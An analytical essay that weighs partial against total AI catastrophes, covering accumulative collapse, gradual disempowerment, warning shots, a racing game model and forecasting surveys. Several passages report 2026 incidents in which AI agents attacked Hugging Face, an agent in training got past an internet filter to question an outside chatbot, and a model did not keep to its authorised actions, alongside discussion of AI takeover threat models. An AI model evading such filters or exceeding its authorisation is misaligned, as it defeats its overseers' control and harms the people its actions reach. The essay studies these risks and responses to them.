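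The number of people an AI could kill is a poor guide to whether it could cause a total catastrophe. A terrorist with an engineered disease might kill fifty million people and still leave the survivors in control of their future. A system that controlled the world's armies and governments might take that control away while killing very few people. The system could even be obedient, if the small group that commanded it used it to rule everyone else permanently.

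## Whether partial disasters prevent a total catastrophe or lead to one

A partial disaster might make a later total catastrophe more likely by leaving societies too weak to cope with the next disaster, or less likely by frightening people into controlling AI while they still can.

A partial disaster could both prompt controls that help prevent a total catastrophe and do damage that makes one more likely. Suppose the risk of a total catastrophe is 10 per cent, and a partial disaster cuts it to 4 per cent if it leads to effective controls but raises it to 12 per cent if it only does damage. The disaster then lowers the risk on average if the chance of effective controls is more than 25 per cent. These figures are invented, but the real effect also depends on how much lasting damage disasters do and how well people learn from them.

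### How smaller disasters could add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. In her decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. In her accumulative hypothesis, less severe disruptions wear down society's resilience over a long period, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

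Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2035, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and trust erosion, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, people can hardly tell faked videos from real ones. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many censor themselves, and automated trading and deceptive financial products have made markets unstable.

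An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse and riots break out. After years of disinformation, people distrust one another and the authorities, which makes it harder to restore order. Faults in AI systems spread the disruption to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

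The collapse in this scenario does not require any AI system to seek power, and deterring one would not have prevented it. But it begins with an attack far larger than any so far.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, examines a similar danger. He divides it into three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
2. Together, these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would have done alone.
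3. The combined harm will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Bales deliberately leaves out most of what Bostrom's account relies on. In his model, no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough that people can use AI tools to keep up, and no AI agent has limitless ambitions.

The first claim is the easiest to support. To show what cyberattacks can cost, Bales cites WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million without AI. His argument depends mostly on the second and third claims, which he does not try to prove. He compares his work to NASA studying how a space mission might fail, and he sets aside the ways AI might help defenders. His model is therefore a reason to investigate the danger, but it does not show how likely it is.

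A failed AI takeover, like the premature attack that Sotala imagined, could start the same kind of sequence. Governments dealing with the turmoil would probably find it harder to cooperate against the next hostile system.

### Strong links and slow recovery

Damage from partial disasters accumulates only if another disaster happens before societies have repaired it. It accumulates faster if the unrepaired damage makes the next disaster worse.

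Suppose each disaster destroys 10 per cent of a society's original ability to function. The table shows the highest level the damage reaches if the disasters keep coming. In the last two columns, every point of unrepaired damage adds half a point or a full point to the damage from the next disaster.

| Damage repaired before the next disaster | No links between disasters | Half a point added | One point added |
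|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 14% | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | Collapse at the 10th disaster |
| 20% | 50% | Collapse at the 7th | Collapse at the 5th |

In this example, a society collapses only if the links are strong and it recovers slowly. If it repairs 80 per cent of the damage each time, it survives even when the links are strong. If it repairs only 20 per cent, it survives when there are no links but loses half its ability to function.

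Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

The pandemic and the CrowdStrike failure are good evidence of strong links, but not of slow recovery. After the pandemic hit, most economies were growing again within two years, and scientists used the same international links to develop and distribute vaccines. Most services recovered quickly after the CrowdStrike failure.

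Recovery from an AI disaster could be slower if the people doing the repairs depended on the systems that had failed. Even then, the collapse would be a total catastrophe only if it were permanent. If the survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild, as RAND's researchers thought, the survivors of a blackout and a financial crash probably could too.

Accumulated damage might more plausibly lead to a permanent loss of control. A government short of money and staff could hand more decisions to AI, or frightened citizens could accept a dictator who promised to restore order and then used AI to stay in power.

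Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less likely than the decisive one, but says researchers need computer simulations to test it. She also suggests weakening the links by not connecting every important system to the same AI.

### Losing control without a disaster

People could also lose control of their future without any disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI system ever tried to seize power and each one did the task it was given.

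Their argument starts from why companies and governments serve people at all. People vote, strike and choose what to buy. Institutions also need people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

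If AI could do all this work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and so can be less responsive to their citizens.

Competition drives the change, as it does in the erosion of control that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. People also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes it harder to do without AI later.

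Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution could rescue people from another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost their job. Citizens would then depend entirely on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from AI would also use their money to influence politicians and public opinion.

People might lose their influence but remain comfortable, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Either would be a total catastrophe if permanent, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could lead to extinction.

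Deterrence is little use against gradual loss of control because there is nobody to deter. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classes this risk as unintentional and as caused by many agents rather than one. Much of the remedy would have to come after companies had adopted AI, by managing how it spreads and making sure people can still afford what they need.

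The argument depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly everything, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people with others. The argument also requires people to give up their influence without first using it to stop the process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would resist. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out this resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the people who now expect to lose work to AI are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI.

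Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. These differences make it less likely that people everywhere would lose their influence in the same way.

His historical examples are weaker than they look because, as he acknowledges, the direct effects of the protests were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that governments could use AI to predict and stop unrest, though people may resist before governments have such systems. Resistance would make a smooth loss of human power less likely, but it might not prevent that loss.

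Jedlička does not find resistance entirely reassuring either. He imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people it has harmed. The conflict could begin before anyone builds a superintelligence, because people expect one. People trying to avoid a gradual loss of control might cause a partial disaster instead.

### The case for resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for adaptation, with resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They say that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

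In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about the same work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. He writes of preparations for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." He recommends improving resilience and helping AI spread.

The blogger Stephen Downes, who does not really agree with Kapoor, summarises Kapoor's objections to extraordinary government intervention: it tends to restrict activities because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, limits the freedom of people not directly responsible for any harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. Resilience instead consists of many smaller interventions.

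In the example of repeated disasters, resilience means repairing more of the damage each time and weakening the links. It protects people against many kinds of disasters, including those that AI does not cause. It is most useful if Narayanan is right about the pace of change, because societies would then have years to learn from each failure.

Making repairs after partial disasters offers much less protection against gradual disempowerment, because nothing breaks. Narayanan wants AI to spread through the economy, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose their influence as this happens. Kapoor's preference for acting on demonstrated harm also works only for disasters that people can recover from, which excludes a permanent loss of control.

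### What makes a warning useful

A warning shot, meaning a limited disaster or near-disaster, can lower the risk of a larger one only if people with the power to act notice it in time and identify its cause. For example, if an AI escapes because its developers cannot control its goals, replacing a faulty password system will not prevent the next escape.

A larger disaster gives a stronger warning but does more harm. A near miss does little harm but is easy to ignore. An epidemic that killed ten million people would get everyone's attention, but it could also leave governments with little time for anything else.

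Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that people will make good use of warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to work out the probable cause, and six of the seven missions later sent to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually cannot trace the fault this way, and instead retrain the system until the behaviour becomes rare.

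The investigation of the Hugging Face attack partly supports this comparison. The agents' written reasoning revealed what most of them were after, which is more than Yudkowsky and Soares might lead one to expect. But it does not explain what in the models' training made them willing to attack a real company, and a developer would need to know that to prevent another such attack.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect any visible disaster to come from a fairly weak system, because a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes. People might learn the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to create a disease, companies could argue that they must hurry to build better AI for fighting pandemics. People may also get used to small escapes by AIs, so that a slightly more competent attempt is no longer news.

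Researchers still dispute whether a laboratory leak started the Covid-19 pandemic, which shows how hard it can be to agree on the cause of a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that a leak had killed millions should have been enough to end the most dangerous virus research.

If Anyone Builds It accepts that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but argues that a warning is most useful to people who already have a plan. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unconnected with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. The book therefore urges governments to prepare now rather than wait for a warning.

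### Why a clear warning might not slow the race

Even a warning that everyone understood might not help if competitors feared losing to each other. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, mathematically describes the "suicide region", in which countries race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off.

Two players are racing to deploy an AI that can do everything people can. Let *π* be the chance that the AI is safe, *V* the value of winning, *I* the cost of deploying, and *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

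Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The leader's payoff exceeds the follower's by πV − I. The loss from the catastrophe cancels out because both players suffer it, whoever deploys first.

Suppose V is 150, I is 10, D is 100 and the AI has an even chance of being safe. The leader's expected payoff is 15 and the follower's is −50, a difference of 65. A warning shot then convinces both players that D, the harm from a catastrophe, is 200. The leader's expected payoff falls to −35 and the follower's to −100, but the difference is still 65. Each player now expects a negative payoff from deploying first but still prefers that to letting the other go first.

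A warning can even speed up the race. If each player thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, this belief raises the advantage of leading by 10 before the warning and by 20 after it. Tan cites company leaders, including Amodei, who justify staying at the front by saying they would be safer than their rivals.

Tan's result depends on what people learn from the warning. In the example, the warning changed only their view of how bad a catastrophe would be. If it also convinced them that the AI had a 20 per cent chance of being safe, the advantage of leading would fall from 65 to 20. The advantage would disappear if they put that chance at about 7 per cent.

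The model also assumes that somebody will deploy. If neither player did, each would get 0. Before the warning, a player would do better by deploying even if its rival had promised to wait, since it would get 15 instead of 0. After the warning, it would do better by waiting if it trusted its rival to wait too. RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly found, in a model where the players choose before the race begins, that cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first.

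Tan replies that once a race has started, each player assumes the other is speeding up. Inspections could reassure both players while they are far from finishing. But near the end, a player that learned its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe system.

Tan concludes that a warning shot will be effective only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. Governments could require a developer to deposit a large sum before deploying, and keep the money if the developer deployed without an independent safety certificate. To remove the problem completely, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from a global catastrophe, which nobody could pay, but a smaller deposit would still help. Governments could also arrange for the winner to share the prize. In the example, going first has no advantage once the follower is guaranteed about 43 per cent of the prize.

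### How companies reacted in 2026

The incidents of 2026 are an early test of these ideas. They did little harm, and investigators could tell which systems were responsible.

OpenAI's first response, described in *Path to Astra* (2026), was to pause some of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and to delay its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of risk in cybersecurity. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

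OpenAI's August pause did not prevent another incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and operation of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked this pause to earlier incidents and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

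Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions are some evidence against the bleakest reading of Tan's model. OpenAI held back a finished product while Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. But OpenAI may have been protecting itself, because a developer whose model exceeds its limits can lose customers and face lawsuits. Tan's model predicts that developers are more cautious when they bear such losses themselves.

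Some company leaders called for everyone to slow down together. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons.

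A company can introduce evaluators without waiting for its rivals or necessarily slowing down. Coordinating the pace of development is much harder. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) had reported in February that Anthropic was dropping its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Tan's model predicts this kind of reasoning, and companies still have reason to think this way after the incidents.

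### How governments reacted

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. He also promised never to "stifle" AI.

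The accord does little to change the payoffs in Tan's model because it requires no deposit and does not share the prize. Auditors could help the companies trust one another, but only if their findings reached the other companies.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the AI industry. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry because of the attack. Either inquiry could uncover useful information, and the Commission's could lead to penalties, but opening an inquiry does not restrict what a company may train or release.

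The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, with further talks due by November. This addresses the problem of trust between rivals more directly, but a government can use such a channel to explain an accident without letting anyone inspect its data centres.

The table shows how these measures stood on 7 October 2026.

| Reaction | Legally binding? | Did it last? |
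|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause in August | No | Two weeks |
| Anthropic's pause of riskier training | No | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's pause in September | No | No fixed end date; OpenAI decides when to resume |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | October release dropped; OpenAI could release it later |
| Promises to admit independent evaluators | No | Less than a month old |
| White House accord | No | Eight days old |
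| Federal and Senate inquiries | No new limits on AI development | No outcome yet |
| US–China incident channel | No enforceable limits | Next talks due by November |

Some binding rules were on the way, but not because of the incidents. New York had already finalised its RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, a law that came into force two weeks after the Hugging Face attack postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

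The warnings of 2026 made companies stop for a while, but by early October they had not produced a binding limit on the race. This partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who expected people to be unprepared, though they also expected a weaker response than OpenAI's. The incidents killed nobody, so they are a poor guide to how governments would react to thousands of deaths. Legislators also usually need more than three months to pass a law.

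## Comparing the probabilities and the stakes

The view that partial disasters are more likely means that AI will more probably cause a disaster that humanity recovers from than one that it doesn't. This is a stronger claim than saying that a catastrophe of any size is at least as likely as a total one. The weaker claim is true by definition, because every total catastrophe is also a catastrophe, so it cannot settle the dispute.

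Whether a permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition. It might kill nobody, and a definition that required ten million deaths would then exclude it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* avoids this problem by counting severe disruption of the global political order as catastrophic, whatever the death toll.

Sienicki and Sienicki divide total catastrophes into those that involve a civilisation-scale disaster and those that do not. The same division works for disasters that kill at least ten million people. It needs three probabilities:

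- *C* is the probability that AI causes such a disaster.
- *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids a total catastrophe if the disaster happens.
- *N* is the probability of a total catastrophe without such a disaster, for example through gradual disempowerment.

P(total) = C(1 − Q) + N

P(partial only) = C · Q

Partial disasters are therefore more likely than total ones when

C(2Q − 1) > N.

If C is 20 per cent and Q is 90 per cent, the chance of a disaster that stays partial is 18 per cent, and partial disasters are more likely unless N is at least 16 per cent. If Q is only 60 per cent, they are more likely only if N is below 4 per cent. If Q is 50 per cent or less, partial disasters cannot be more likely, however many ways there are to cause one.

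RAND's doubts about extinction are a reason to set Q fairly high, though they have little bearing on loss of control. Someone who expects a takeover with few deaths, or a gradual loss of control, will set N high and may conclude that total catastrophe is more likely.

Q can also fall when the world becomes safer. Suppose better safeguards cut the chance of a recoverable disaster from 18 to 8 per cent but leave the chance of an unrecoverable one at 2 per cent. Q drops from 90 to 80 per cent, although neither risk has grown. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend comparing the combined probabilities rather than Q alone.

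### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

Barrett and Baum's six conditions form a conjunctive model, in which the catastrophe happens only if every condition is met. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, lists Joseph Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI as a conjunctive example and Nate Soares's as a disjunctive one. Both men were modelling existential catastrophe, so a disjunctive argument can support a prediction of total catastrophe as well as partial catastrophe.

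Suppose a catastrophe needs six independent conditions, each with a 70 per cent chance. Its probability is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. Now suppose a different catastrophe can happen in any of five independent ways, each with a 5 per cent chance. The probability that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The second catastrophe is nearly twice as likely, even though each of the five ways is much less likely than any of the six conditions.

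The conditions are probably not independent. A very fast takeoff, for instance, would make an AI harder both to contain and to deter. Suppose a fast takeoff has an even chance of happening, and each of the six conditions has a 90 per cent chance of being met with one and a 50 per cent chance without. Each condition still has a 70 per cent chance overall, but the chance of meeting all six rises to 27 per cent.

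Links between the five routes have the opposite effect. Poor security, for example, might make all of them more likely. If there is a one-in-five chance that security is poor, and each route has a 21 per cent chance of leading to disaster when it is poor and a 1 per cent chance otherwise, the average for each route is still 5 per cent. But the disasters are now more likely to occur together, so the chance of at least one falls to 18 per cent.

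| | Independent | Partly linked | Completely linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six conditions, all necessary, 70% each | 12% | 27% | 70% |
| Five routes, any one sufficient, 5% each | 23% | 18% | 5% |

The estimate also depends on the number of steps. If someone splits each of the six conditions into two, each of the twelve steps needs a probability of about 84 per cent to keep the answer at 12 per cent. People can easily forget this and give every step 70 per cent, which sounds reasonable for an uncertain event but lowers the answer to 1.4 per cent, though nothing about the world has changed. With lists of routes to disaster, splitting can inflate the estimate. Ten independent routes at 5 per cent each give a 40 per cent chance of disaster, even if they are only the original five described in more detail.

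Sienicki and Sienicki give another reason not to multiply risk factors such as capability, autonomy and access. If one factor is zero, the product is zero, which is correct only if that factor is necessary for harm. A terrorist could do great harm with an AI that had almost no autonomy. The effects of an AI's action could also continue after the system had stopped running.

The same problem affects estimates of recovery. Suppose that after a disaster humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each of three outcomes: extinction, permanent collapse and permanent loss of control. Multiplying these chances, which assumes the outcomes are independent, gives a 73 per cent chance of avoiding all three. The true figure could be as high as 90 per cent if the outcomes always occur together, or as low as 70 per cent if no two ever do. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical estimate of the risk because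 nobody has measured how strongly its parts depend on one another.

Carlsmith estimated probabilities for his conditions, and Rose Hadshar lists four of the six in an article written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions. He gave a 65 per cent chance that people could build and afford advanced planning systems by 2070, an 80 per cent chance that there would be strong incentives to use them, and a 40 per cent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones. He gave a 65 per cent chance that some of these systems would seek power in ways that did great damage, such as a trillion dollars' worth.

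Carlsmith's estimates imply about a 14 per cent chance that AI systems seek power in ways that cause at least a trillion dollars of damage. He put the chance of existential catastrophe at 5 per cent, which leaves 9 per cent for damaging attempts that stop short of one. So even in a model designed to study takeover, a limited disaster is nearly twice as likely as a total one. But the threshold for catastrophe in Bostrom and Ćirković's book is ten trillion dollars, so some of these attempts would do too little damage to count as partial catastrophes.

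### Forecasts of both outcomes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people forecast global risks and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in the risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They last revised their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as one that killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar reports these median forecasts:

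| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Subtracting the probability of extinction from that of catastrophe gives a rough probability of a catastrophe with survivors. By 2100, this is 9 per cent for the experts, three times their extinction figure, and 1.75 per cent for the superforecasters, nearly five times their extinction figure. Both groups therefore thought a catastrophe with survivors more likely than extinction, although the experts' probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'.

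These figures don't quite match the distinction between partial and total catastrophes. The tournament's threshold of ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so its definition leaves out a disaster that kills 50 million, as well as a permanent loss of control with few deaths. The forecasts therefore probably understate both kinds of catastrophe, and it is hard to say which they understate more.

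The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice the chance they gave AI. But they put the chance of nuclear extinction at only 0.074 per cent. Their figures imply that about 18 per cent of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 2 per cent of nuclear ones. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* likewise argues that humanity would find it much harder to recover from an AI catastrophe than from others.

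The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree, but *The Extinction Tournament*, an article on Astral Codex Ten, reports that they disagreed about most of the risks. Part of the disagreement about AI was over whether very advanced systems would arrive at all. When the organisers later asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour existed by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent, so the gap narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold.

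A later project brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical to find out why they disagreed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that their forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by about 20 percentage points. The issues they examined explained only about one point of that gap. The groups were much closer on the probability that AI would do severe harm over the next thousand years, including extinction, major falls in population and widespread misery. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent.

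The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents newer forecasts, from May and June 2026. The median expert gives a 2 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10 per cent chance if it is rapid. The published results don't include a matching forecast for extinction.

The forecasts do include a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gives this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. The forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. These estimates are good evidence that informed people expect serious accidents, but an accident that killed 50 people would be far below the threshold for a partial catastrophe.

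*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers. It describes a late 2025 Delphi study of 24 risks, in which 272 experts answered anonymously and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Assuming no new safety measures, the experts put the chance of such an outcome by 2030 above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

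If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because they did not ask for a combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

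The 2026 forecasts suggest that the Delphi figures may be too high. The median forecaster thought that if an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Applied to the 2026 experts' forecast for 2050, that implies a chance of about 16 per cent by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a single category of risk a higher probability than that, even though their financial threshold was the same and their threshold for deaths was much higher. Their definition also covered harm to rights and democracy, which could explain some of the difference.

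Other surveys use the word "catastrophe" for total disasters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) draws on expert surveys to put the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence at 15 per cent and the risk of extinction at around 5 per cent. But it counts a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe, so the difference between the figures does not measure the risk of partial disasters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The question did not cover smaller disasters.

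### Estimates from survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might escape destruction. They describe four:

1. **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. **Alignment.** Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
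4. **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any system that wants to.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of failure. Each chance is conditional on the previous stories having failed, so the multiplication does not require the failures to be independent.

If each story has a 50 per cent chance of success when its turn comes, the risk of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. A pessimist who gives each story 10 per cent gets 66 per cent, while an optimist who gives each 90 per cent gets 0.01 per cent. The two differ only ninefold about whether any one story will fail, but 6,561-fold about the final risk. Someone who puts each story's chance between 5 and 25 per cent gets a range of 32 to 81 per cent. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24 per cent, which is an arithmetical slip.)

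Cappelen and colleagues think the extreme optimist is unreasonable. Even if there is an 80 per cent chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful, alignment and oversight must together have at least a 75 per cent chance of success to keep the risk at 5 per cent or below.

That conclusion assumes there are no other ways to survive, but rival AI systems might defeat the hostile one, or it might attack too early and fail. A fifth survival story with a 50 per cent chance would halve every estimate. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that other stories could be added, but doubt that they would justify extreme optimism.

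Their figures also cover a few thousand years, much longer than the tournament's time span, and include near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't include an AI that governs humanity but leaves people free in their private lives. They also don't cover partial disasters, which could happen in any of the four stories, even a technical plateau.

### How little anyone can check

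Individual opinions vary as widely as these calculations. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, considers it effectively zero.

It will be decades before anyone can score forecasts of extinction by 2100, so the 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of the risk, but Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. They may have predicted their colleagues' answers well without being better at predicting the future.

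By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but that both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given a 7.2 per cent chance to the result that AI systems achieved on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while experts had given it 25 per cent. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk somewhat less, but a weak one, because forecasters who misjudge test scores may still be right about extinction.

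Even survival until 2100 would be weak evidence about which group's forecast was better. The median expert put the chance of survival at 97 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 99.6 per cent. Someone who began with equal confidence in both forecasts would then favour the superforecasters by only 50.7 to 49.3.

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to test. The general public gave a 35 per cent chance to an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave it 62 per cent. If no such event occurred, someone who had started with equal confidence in both groups would favour the public by 63 to 37. Evidence about partial disasters will therefore accumulate faster, although it may not reveal much about total ones.

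### Likelihood and importance

A less likely disaster can still matter more. A 10 per cent chance of a disaster that kills 50 million people amounts to 5 million expected deaths. A 1 per cent chance of one that kills all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million, sixteen times as many. The expected deaths are equal when the chance of extinction is about 0.06 per cent.

The tournament's experts and superforecasters both put the probability of extinction by 2100 above that level. Cappelen and colleagues' extreme optimist puts it below, at 0.01 per cent, which implies 0.8 million expected deaths. So a person can rank extinction below partial disasters only if they think extinction is much less likely than the typical forecaster does, or expect the partial disasters to be larger.

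On the experts' figures, a 3 per cent chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths. The 9 per cent chance of a survivable catastrophe would mean as many deaths if such catastrophes killed 2.7 billion people on average, about a third of humanity. If a disaster killed 50 million people and also raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the added risk would mean another 80 million expected deaths.

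A count of expected deaths leaves out the harm of a permanent dictatorship that kills nobody, as well as the loss of everyone who would have been born later. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 100 million births a year. Extinction would then prevent a trillion births, so a 1 per cent chance of it would mean 10 billion fewer expected births, in addition to the 80 million expected deaths. A disaster from which humanity recovered would leave most of that future intact. For people who give future lives the same weight as present ones, extinction is therefore far more than twice as bad as a disaster that kills half of humanity.

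Many people reject that conclusion. Some think that a person who never exists loses nothing, so preventing births is not a harm comparable to killing. They can still give extinction extra weight for other reasons, such as the loss of everything earlier generations hoped to pass on, but they have no reason to multiply the harm by a trillion.

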